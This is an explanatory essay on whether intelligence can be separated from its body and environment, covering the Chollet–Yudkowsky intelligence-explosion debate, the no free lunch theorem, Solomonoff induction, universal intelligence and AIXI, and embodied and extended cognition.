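# Whether intelligence can be separated from its environment: bodies, data access and what AI can do

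## Four claims about intelligence and its environment

Many philosophers, psychologists and roboticists think intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment and, for humans, a culture, so a better brain alone would change little. They reject the common view of intelligence as a property that a single brain or machine has more or less of, wherever it is. Others reply that some learning methods work across very many environments, and that engineers can give a machine senses, data and ways to act. The question matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because today's leading systems started with text and now operate computers and, in some cases, robots.

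François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, stated the first view in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better successor, which builds a better one still, and so on. Chollet argued that this cannot happen because intelligence is "situational". In his view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and whenever one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

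Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that nobody solves problems independently of an environment, but denied that this sets any useful limit on ability. He argued that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees.

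In much of the exchange, Chollet and Yudkowsky interpret the same facts differently. Chollet wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have walked on the Moon, which evolution did not prepare them to do. Chollet observed that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are close variants of one design, so the differences between people provide little evidence about what a different design could do.

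### Observation and action

In a simple model, a system receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call the system an agent and add a goal, because without one nobody could observe how intelligent the agent was. One run of the loop can be written as a sequence, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where o is an observation and a is an action. The agent is a rule that turns the sequence so far into the next action. The environment supplies the next observation. It consists of everything outside the system, physical or digital, that the system can receive information from or act on.

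For a person making soup, the environment is the kitchen, the senses are sight, smell, touch and taste, and the actions include chopping, stirring and turning down the flame. Stirring changes the soup, and the cook tastes the next spoonful to decide whether to add salt. A chess program has a much simpler environment, with only a board and an opponent. It observes the position after each of the opponent's moves, and its only actions are legal moves.

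A language model with a web browser has the web as its environment, along with the people who write and answer there. It observes the text, and often the images, of the page it has opened, and it acts by clicking and typing. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes such a system from a robot by the immediate action. A click may lead to a parcel being delivered, but only because another system carries out the order, whereas a robot's own movement changes the physical scene it will observe next.

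Without the browser, a language model is barely part of the loop. It is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an immense collection of text from across the internet, and they train many models on pictures and sound as well. With text, the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers when the prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the next stage, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that are correct.

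The same developers turn the model into an agent by giving it a goal, usually in ordinary language, and tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a browser. The result of each action becomes the model's next input. The software that feeds the model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

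Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes an extreme version of this arrangement in a thought experiment. The agent runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools as code and moves around the internet. A cooperative human sets the goals and does what the agent asks, such as getting past a website's bot check or transferring money, but contributes no ideas. If told to earn a certain sum by a deadline, the agent could sell code fixes and data processing, work out which pays better and do more of it.

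Ma and Narayanan conclude that an intelligent agent needs an environment that has consistent rules and gives feedback on its actions, but that it does not need a body. The human helper weakens the example a little, because the agent borrows the helper's body and legal identity where the web requires them. But the helper provides only a means of action, and the agent does all the planning. "Embodiment" means having a body through which a system senses and acts. Ma and Narayanan count only physical bodies, while other researchers include simulated ones.

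### What "inseparable" can mean

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems with bodies, contains a typical modern version of the view that intelligence cannot be separated from its environment. In this version, intelligent behaviour emerges from the interplay of agent, body and environment, and agents acquire skills through active exploration rather than by passively taking in data. These are separate claims, one about what intelligence is and the other about how a mind acquires skills, and a person could believe either one alone.

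Chollet combined three claims about intelligence in *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that one "cannot really define intelligence anymore" if the brain, the body or the environment is missing. He also said that people keep much of their intelligence outside their heads, in notes, books and computers, and that the brain is not what limits the achievements of very smart people. His earlier essay made a fourth claim, that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

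The definitional claim is that "intelligent" has meaning only relative to a stated class of problems or environments. In the loop, the measure of success depends on both the agent and the environment, so anyone who ranks agents alone has already chosen, perhaps without noticing, which environments count and how much. Legg and Hutter accept this openly. They compared ten definitions by psychologists and other experts and found that all of them describe an individual dealing with an external environment, problem or situation. They then defined intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition does not mention a body or an upbringing, and it sets no upper limit on intelligence.

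Rankings that flip when the list of problems changes, as they do for the cook and the chess program, support the definitional claim. Chollet also cited the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky did not dispute that intelligence is relative to a set of problems, but he replied that the class of problems humans can solve is "potentially very, very broad". If one system did best on every class of problems anyone named, the definitional claim would still be true but would make little practical difference.

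The constitutive claim is much more contentious. It is the claim that body and surroundings are part of the thinking itself or, in its strongest form, that there is no thinking without them. Someone multiplying 347 by 86 on paper writes down partial products, looks back at them and adds. A defender of the claim counts the paper as part of the calculation, while others would call it an aid.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines an agent as fully embodied when its sensors, its rule for choosing actions and its moving parts all belong to the state of the environment, so that events there can change how it senses, decides and moves. A burnt hand changes how a cook chops, but no position on a chessboard can damage a chess program's way of choosing moves. Embodiment can also be partial, as in a simulated creature whose eyesight fades unless it keeps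 finding some resource. It does not seem to require flesh. The internet agent of Ma and Narayanan edits the files that serve as its memory, so part of the agent lies inside the environment it acts on.

Someone can accept the constitutive claim and reject the other three. If engineers copied an experienced robot part for part, including its memory, the copy would have a body and surroundings to think with from its first minute, even though it never went through a period of development. The same person could hold that intelligence is one fixed quantity, like mass, which whole robots have and bare processors do not. They could also expect the robot to achieve more with every improvement to its processor.

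Evidence on this point is hard to get because thinking depends on many things that nobody counts as part of it, such as the brain's blood supply. A useful experiment would take away the body, or the paper, and deliver the same information another way. If the thinking carried on unchanged, the missing part had only supplied information. If the thinking broke down, that would favour the constitutive claim.

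The developmental claim is that a mind becomes intelligent only by growing up with suitable senses, actions and company. Chollet's essay supported it with the cases of children raised outside human culture and a thought experiment about a newborn human brain in an octopus's body. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues for a version that applies to current AI. Reed says that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most kinds of work the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Programming is the exception, because the work itself is text. Learning other jobs from text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed concludes that AI systems will master most of the economy only by working in it.

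Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess. He thinks agents could learn without a body, either through computer controls or through text, if people translate more of the world into it. He doesn't infer a ceiling, and he expects superintelligence to arrive, but more slowly and in the open. He therefore accepts a form of the developmental claim but rejects the conclusion Chollet drew from it.

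To support the developmental claim, researchers would need to find an ability that does not develop without a particular experience, whatever else is provided in its place. A system that acquires the same ability another way is evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and played far better than any person. This result shows that learning Go does not require other players. It does not show that practice is unnecessary, because the program practiced by playing against itself. Such practice is easier in Go because, unlike contract negotiation and most other activities, it has fixed rules and a clear winner at the end of every game.

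According to the achievement claim, an intelligent system's surroundings limit what it accomplishes more than its ability does. This is in tension with the strongest constitutive claim, because anyone who says the bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain is already distinguishing between the two. Chollet himself made this distinction on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called the performance of a brain without a worthy problem "potential intelligence".

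In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) accepts much of this claim but not all of it. He agrees with Chollet that the individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. But he is willing to assign IQ scores to algorithms, and he thinks a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up science. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Florent Crivello guesses that for most people, the century of their birth determines 99 percent of what they can control and their IQ less than 1 percent, but that brains are in short supply at the frontier of knowledge. Researchers can test such guesses by holding ability fixed and varying the surroundings, then doing the reverse. This is fairly easy with AI, because they can run one model with and without tools, or several models with the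 same tools.

Separating the claims also exposes the weak point in Chollet's argument. To show that better brains would change little, he needs the achievement claim to hold for machines as well as people, because the other three claims are not enough. The definitional claim sets no limits. The constitutive claim implies that engineers should improve the body and tools along with the brain, but not that they would fail. The developmental claim implies slow progress only if the necessary experience takes a long time to gather, and Yudkowsky objected that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot.

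### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing thought this need not cause much concern, because Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. His proposal thus kept the role of teaching in what is now the developmental claim but dropped most of the role of the body.

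On the last page, Turing asked where to begin. He wrote that many people would choose a very abstract activity such as chess. One could also give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing said he did not know the right answer but thought that "both approaches should be tried".

Turing had been less even-handed two years before his 1950 paper. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* traces that paper to a 1947 talk and a 1948 report, neither published in his lifetime. In the report, "Intelligent Machinery", he imagined a machine with cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body and worked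 on games, languages, codes and mathematics. Learning a language struck him as the most impressive task. He doubted it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and moving about, though language models have since learned to write fluent English from text alone.

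## Whether any learning method can be general

Chollet bases his case against general intelligence on the no free lunch theorem, under which no method beats chance across all possible problems. In the passage that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply for MIRI, Chollet infers that a method is good or bad only in relation to particular problems, and therefore that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

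The middle step is the definitional claim, and someone can accept it without accepting the conclusion. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "all possible problems" includes.

### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search problems. In one such problem, each location in a finite grid hides a number, and the aim is to find a low number in as few looks as possible. A search method is any rule that picks the next location based on the numbers found so far, and repeat looks at the same location don't count. They proved that all methods perform identically on average over every possible way of hiding the numbers. On that average, a method that heads for lower numbers does no better than one that heads for higher numbers or one that picks at random. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must lose to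 it by the same total amount on the rest.

The same thing happens with predicting coin flips, where the full set of problems fits in a small table. Three flips can come out in eight ways. Suppose three rules each guess every flip before it lands. One always guesses heads, one guesses that each flip will match the previous one, and one guesses that it will differ. The last two have no previous flip to use at the start, so they guess heads first. The table counts each rule's correct guesses.

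| Sequence | Always heads | Repeat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| HTH | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| HTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| THH | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| TTH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A cleverer rule would also get 12. After two heads, the sequence must be HHH or HHT, and the table gives both the same weight. Before every flip, exactly half of the sequences that fit the flips so far continue with heads.

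Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example closer to ordinary learning. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which gives 9 for 0.

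Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience alone cannot teach people which functions to expect, because finding out which kinds of problem are common is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a very large population computes one fixed function from birth, and every possible function is equally common. On each of three days, the creatures are given a number, and only those that give the right answer survive. On the fourth day, the survivors are given a new number and do no better than chance, because all answers to it are still equally common among them.

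A learner that beats chance must therefore start with a prior, an assumption about which patterns are likely. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim to "general learning" presupposes some structured range of tasks, even if no one states it. This repeats the definitional claim, which is correct as mathematics.

### Equal weights and the real world

The problem with Chollet's conclusion is that it relies on equal weights. If every sequence of 1,001 flips is equally likely, then a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as 1,001 heads. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who believed in those weights would see a coin land heads a thousand times and still offer even odds on the next flip. The weights describe a world without regularities, where learning would be impossible.

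In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial. He took it to mean only that nobody can outdo brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and he wrote that citing it to establish anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He said that computer scientists have a standard for proving things impossible and that Chollet's essay fell far short of it. He found the near-certainty of some enthusiasts on the other side just as unwarranted.

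In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online forum discussion of Chollet's essay, one participant defended the essay's argument and accepted its implication that if general intelligence means a method that can solve every problem, only random search and its variants qualify. This is consistent, but hardly anyone who talks about general intelligence means random search. Another participant answered that a superintelligent machine would only need to outperform humans in this universe, even if it were helpless in a random one.

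Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote in the original paper that no practitioner faces a set of problems that are all equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving results about other weightings, and says that the theorems are not an argument for it.

The exact tie between methods also holds only under narrow conditions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of equally likely search problems, methods tie exactly when shuffling any problem's numbers among its locations always gives another problem in the set. Maps of real terrain don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights in a map of the Alps produces noise. They think the classes of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to meet it. *No-Free-Lunch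 Theorems in the continuum* (2014) examines functions of real numbers, where locations form a continuous line instead of a finite list, and finds that the theorem fails there except in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert replies that knowing the world has some structure does not tell anyone which learning method suits it. Averaged over every possible kind of structure, all methods again perform equally well. He imagines two scientists who test the same set of learning algorithms on held-back data. One keeps the algorithm that scores best, and the other keeps the one that scores worst. Without an assumption about the world, there is no mathematical reason to prefer the first scientist, because the second does equally well on average across all possible worlds. Everyone prefers the first anyway, but according to Wolpert, nobody has formally stated the assumption behind that preference. The philosopher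 David Hume raised the underlying problem in the eighteenth century, when he argued that past experience gives no logical guarantee about the future.

Yet this answer does not help Chollet, because Hume's problem is as serious for a specialist as for a generalist. Past success does not guarantee future success for a Go program or for a physicist. People who argue about whether AI can be general already accept that the past is a guide to the future. They disagree about how detailed a learner's prior has to be. Chollet would be right for practical purposes if each kind of problem needed its own built-in assumption, but wrong if one weak assumption, such as that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, were enough for nearly all of them.

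Some recent work takes the second view. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the theorem as a possible objection to any formal account of intelligence, and argues that intelligence only has to suit the problems that occur in worlds with regularities. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) says that the learning problems people care about have a lot of structure in common, and that the built-in biases of neural networks match it well.

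### The price of generality

Yudkowsky compared several ways of predicting coin flips, from narrow to broad. The narrowest is a rule that gives heads a 73 percent chance on every flip. No method does better on a coin with exactly that bias, but the rule cannot adjust to any other coin.

Laplace's rule of succession is broader. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip. The formula follows from assuming that the coin has a fixed bias and that every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. Before the first flip, the probability is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about 0.67.

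We can compare the rules by measuring their losses in bits. A rule loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. A fifty-fifty prediction always loses one bit, and a confident mistake loses much more. The table gives each rule's total loss over 200 flips for three different coins.

| Heads in 200 flips | Always 50–50 | Fixed at 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
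| 146 | 200.0 | 168.3 | 172.0 |
| 14 | 200.0 | 357.7 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 200.0 | 234.3 | 203.5 |

When 146 of 200 flips are heads, exactly 73 percent, Laplace's rule loses only about 3.7 bits more than the rule fixed at 73 percent, which is less than the loss from four blind guesses. With 14 heads, the fixed rule does far worse than blind guessing, while Laplace's rule does far better. With a fair coin, there is nothing to learn, and Laplace's rule still loses only 3.5 bits more than blind guessing. But Yudkowsky noted that built-in knowledge is worth a lot to anyone whose survival depends on the first few flips, because much of the extra loss comes then.

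Laplace's rule counts heads and tails but ignores their order. If the 100 heads alternate perfectly with 100 tails, it still loses 203.5 bits, though a person would notice the pattern within about a dozen flips. A person would also spot a repeating HTT, while the rule's estimate would only approach a one-third chance of heads.

A program can gain this ability with little added loss on other sequences. Suppose it gives half of its initial weight to Laplace's rule, a quarter to strict alternation starting with heads, and a quarter to strict alternation starting with tails. On an alternating sequence of any length, it loses at most two bits in total. On every other sequence, it loses at most one bit more than Laplace's rule alone. In general, a mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any rule in it, where w is that rule's initial weight. Ebtekar and colleagues use this bound.

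Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, puts every possible computer program into the mixture. A program's initial share of belief halves with each extra bit of its length, so short programs get most of the belief. The method is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. If a 100-bit program generates the data, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 100 bits compared with someone who had that program from the start, even over billions of flips.

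Nobody can build a machine that does this, because it would have to work out which programs will ever produce another bit of output, and Turing proved in 1937 that no program can do that in general. Real predictors also face a second limit. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program, about equally fast, can compute its predictions and confidently predict the opposite. On a sequence where the second program is always right, the first will keep predicting worse than the second forever. Because such a sequence is perfectly orderly rather than random, this is a better argument than the no free lunch theorem against complete generality in a real machine. But the sequence has to be tailored to the predictor it defeats, and it is hard to think of anything that would produce one except an opponent with a copy of the predictor.

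Solomonoff induction also depends on the choice of programming language, because a pattern that takes few symbols in one language may take many in another. A translator program of fixed length converts one language into the other, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to the prediction loss. With a badly chosen language, though, that length could be enormous.

Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by letting programs look things up. To someone with a library, "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of the play. Someone without one would need the full text or a compressed copy, either of which is far longer than three words. The researchers call everything that a learner can already consult its "information vantage point". They prove that a rival can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that the rival's own code contains extra information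 about the data, which means it had part of the answer in advance. So even the ideal learner depends on the information within its reach as well as its method, but it does not need any particular body.

Wolpert holds that results of this kind leave his theorem intact, because they assume a prior that favours short programs and then show that some methods do well under it. That is true, and Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every learner needs a prior. They defend this one by arguing that short programs are the ones a learner could plausibly obtain. They also see early signs that neural networks share the bias. For instance, a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random setting that fits the data is likely to compute a fairly simple function. It is still unknown whether this preference extends to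 all short programs.

### A single score for all environments

Predicting a coin flip does not change how the coin lands, but an agent's actions do affect what it sees next. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a score for agents of any kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The agent is π (pi), and μ (mu) is an environment. With each observation, the environment sends the agent a reward, a number that indicates how good the current situation is. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

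One of their sample environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. An agent that keeps count and changes its guess when the coins turn out to be biased will also do well in the many versions of the game with unfair coins. Each of those versions is another environment in the sum, so this agent's score is higher.

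The factor 2^(−K(μ)) replaces equal weights, which cannot add up to one across infinitely many environments. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, which people already treat as a part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent's decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

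No one can compute K exactly, so the score can only be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

Hutter had earlier defined an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It uses a version of Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. It can still be worse than other agents at a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge of our world. Google's driving software would drive better, but would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. The rule fixed at 0.73 has the same kind of advantage in the environment that suits it.

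The more damaging objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a constant. This limit is reassuring for prediction, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is not reassuring for agents.

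Their proof uses a reference machine that gives one strange environment a very large weight. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as doing nothing, but if the agent ever deviates, its reward drops to zero permanently. An AIXI that uses this machine starts out almost certain that it is in this environment, so it does nothing and never learns that acting would have been safe. It deviates only if the rewards it expects from following the policy are close to zero. A predictor with an equally bad prior would recover, because it sees the next flip whatever it predicts.

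Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum by choosing the machine. They could also push the score of any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, as close as they liked to the maximum. In one example, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half right. They concluded that the Legg and Hutter measure is "entirely subjective".

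These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Forcing the agent to explore helps more, because the agent then eventually does about as well as its situation allows, whichever machine it started with. But it must try actions that it expects to have extremely bad results. It may also fall into a trap where its actions make no difference, and doing as well as the situation allows then means very little.

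### Comparing breadth without a score

Some methods are more general than others, even if no single number can rank them all. A method can reasonably be called more general than a rival if it does nearly as well wherever the rival does well, and also does well in places where the rival fails. In this sense, Laplace's rule is more general than the rule fixed at 0.73, and the three-part mixture is more general than Laplace's rule. Neither comparison requires assuming how likely the various coins are, so neither depends on the choice of a reference machine. Both do depend on what counts as "nearly", because a loss of 3.7 bits is trivial over 200 flips but could matter a great deal over five.

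Chollet is therefore right that ability is relative to a class of problems, but some classes are much broader than others, and the no free lunch theorem doesn't limit how broad a class of orderly problems one method can handle. His conclusion holds only if "general" means better than chance on every problem, including noise. Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, has used similar ideas to deny that human intelligence is general.

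Yudkowsky called his ordering informal and meant it for large differences. That seems right, because in many pairs of minds, neither passes the strict test for being more general than the other. An unaided human couldn't survive in an octopus's habitat, nor could an octopus survive in an office. The case for calling humans more general is that they have worked out how to visit the seabed and the Moon, which have little in common with the savannah except the laws of physics.

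## Whether thinking requires a body

Solomonoff's ideal learner depends on the information it can access but not on any particular body. Defenders of the constitutive claim reject this picture. They hold that the body and its surroundings are part of thinking itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, the many versions of this view agree that cognition, which includes perceiving, remembering and reasoning, requires a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* gives a common objection, that bodies only cause or assist thinking.

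The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a car to explain the difference between being part of something and enabling it. A motor is part of what makes something a car. Fuel only makes it run, and a car with an empty tank is still a car. The dispute is about whether the body is part of thinking, like the motor, or only enables it, like the fuel.

### Four views

Researchers group the main positions as "4E cognition", for embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. The embodied view has a weak and a strong form. The table applies each to a blind person finding their way with a white cane, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

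| View | Claim | The white cane |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly embodied | Thinking uses brain areas that normally handle sensing and movement | The brain's map of the arm grows to include the cane |
| Strongly embodied | Parts of the body outside the brain help to make up the thinking | With a shorter arm, the person would have to learn the skill again |
| Embedded | Thinking depends causally on the surroundings | Raised markings in streets and stations make the cane more useful |
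| Enacted | Abilities to act help to make up perceiving and thinking | Using the cane changes what the person perceives and can do |
| Extended | Tools can be part of the thinking | The cane is part of the ability to navigate |

Two of these claims, that thinking is weakly embodied and that it is embedded, are compatible with the idea that the brain does all the thinking. The evidence for weak embodiment includes the finding that the word "kick" activates the brain area for the foot, but a brain could have that area with no foot attached. Hardly anyone denies that thinking is embedded. The constitutive claim therefore depends on strong embodiment, enactment or extension.

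Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues tested whether another part of the body could stand in for the eyes. They mounted a camera on a blind person's head and turned its images into patterns of touch on the skin. After some hours of practice, the person could recognise the shape of a table and the chairs around it. A camera and some skin could replace the eyes, so the eyes had only supplied information. But the method worked only if the person controlled where the camera pointed, as defenders of the enacted view would expect. This is evidence that perception needs a loop of action and observation, but weaker evidence that it needs a body, because a motorised camera mount can also provide the action.

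Results about tools are harder to interpret. The feelSpace belt has 30 small motors around the waist, and only the one facing north vibrates. People who had worn it for six weeks judged directions and distances in a virtual town or landscape better than people who had not. In another study, eight of nine wearers reported a new sense of space. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that the belt extends the mind. A sceptic can accept these results and say that the belt supplies a compass bearing, which the brain learns to use.

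### Skill without an inner model

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that intelligence depends first on bodily skill. The AI researchers he criticised in the 1970s and 1980s tried to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus thought that most intelligent behaviour involves neither. For example, people in a lift shuffle until they are a proper distance apart without planning to, and few could say what that distance is. A tennis player returns a fast ball without first planning the stroke.

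Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, argued that learning and skilful action, which he considered the most basic forms of intelligent behaviour, do not need representations, or inner descriptions of the world. He took two ideas from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The "intentional arc" is the tight connection between body and world, in which an active body stores its skills as tendencies to respond to situations. "Maximal grip" is the body's tendency to keep adjusting until it has the best hold on a situation, as when a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting to see it properly. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus added that things look different to a skilled person because they call for increasingly refined responses.

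If he is right, explicit reasoning is a late addition to skill that belongs to a body in a situation. Without the body, nothing would have the skill, and a machine with only explicit reasoning would lack what that reasoning builds on.

But Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, replied that Dreyfus's examples rule out only representations made of concepts. The tennis player's brain may still contain an estimate of the ball's speed and direction, even though the player has no sentence in mind about it. Dreyfus also conceded that simulated neural networks have crucial structural features of the intentional arc. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections rather than in a list of facts, and it runs on an ordinary computer. His criticism was therefore much more damaging to the rule-based AI of his day than it is to language models, which are neural networks.

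Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a similar idea to robots. "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) argued that perception and movement must be the hard part of intelligence, because they took far longer to evolve than language and reason. Brooks thought robots should rely on what they currently sense instead of a detailed internal model of the world. He built their control systems in layers, each linking sensors to motors, and made sure each layer worked in the real world before adding another. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see.

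The robot Herbert collected empty soda cans in an ordinary office while people walked about. It had a laser scanner, an arm and several slow 8-bit processors, but no map of the office and no overall plan for fetching a can. When its wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm began to reach. When something broke a light beam between its fingers, the hand closed. If a person put a can straight into the hand, Herbert would carry it off just as it would a can it had found.

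The approach worked well for tasks of this kind, and Brooks's company iRobot later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. It made little progress on tasks that depend on things a robot cannot currently sense, such as planning a journey or working out what would happen if a door were locked. Engineers also had to design the layers by hand, and each new layer could interfere with the old ones. In the 1990s, Brooks's group built Cog, a humanoid robot that they hoped would acquire abilities roughly as an infant does, but Cog never came close to a child's intelligence.

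Brooks's position was also less extreme than his title suggests. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later explanation that he had rejected traditional AI's representations and explicit goals, but that a robot may contain "partial models of the world". His robots are good evidence that some useful behaviour needs very little inner modelling, but they do not show that the same method can produce reasoning about absent things.

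Oren Etzioni agreed with Brooks that researchers should build complete agents in real environments, but not that the agents had to be robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments there cost less and require less expertise than experiments with robots. Today's software agents work in such environments.

### Otto's notebook

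Defenders of the extended view start from tools rather than bodily skill. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape a quarter turn in their imagination, but about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. They often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before deciding where to put it.

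Clark and Chalmers then imagined a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work outside the skull, and Clark and Chalmers saw no other relevant difference. They concluded that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking outside, which philosophers call the parity principle.

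Their more famous argument applies the principle to beliefs. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this address even before she recalled it.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of what it does. It is available when Inga needs it, she trusts it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walks.
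3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. The address in the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.
4. Whether information is inside or outside the skin does not, by itself, make the difference between having a belief and lacking one.
5. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

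Clark and Chalmers answered several objections in advance. One was that somebody could steal Otto's notebook, and they replied that Inga could also get drunk and forget. Another was that Otto has to look at his notebook, and they replied that the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they are still memories. For the notebook to count as part of his mind, they said, Otto must consult it regularly, have easy access to it and trust its contents automatically, and perhaps he must also have accepted the information in the past. Most people's use of the internet would not meet these conditions. Clark and Chalmers also allowed that conscious experiences may depend only on the brain.

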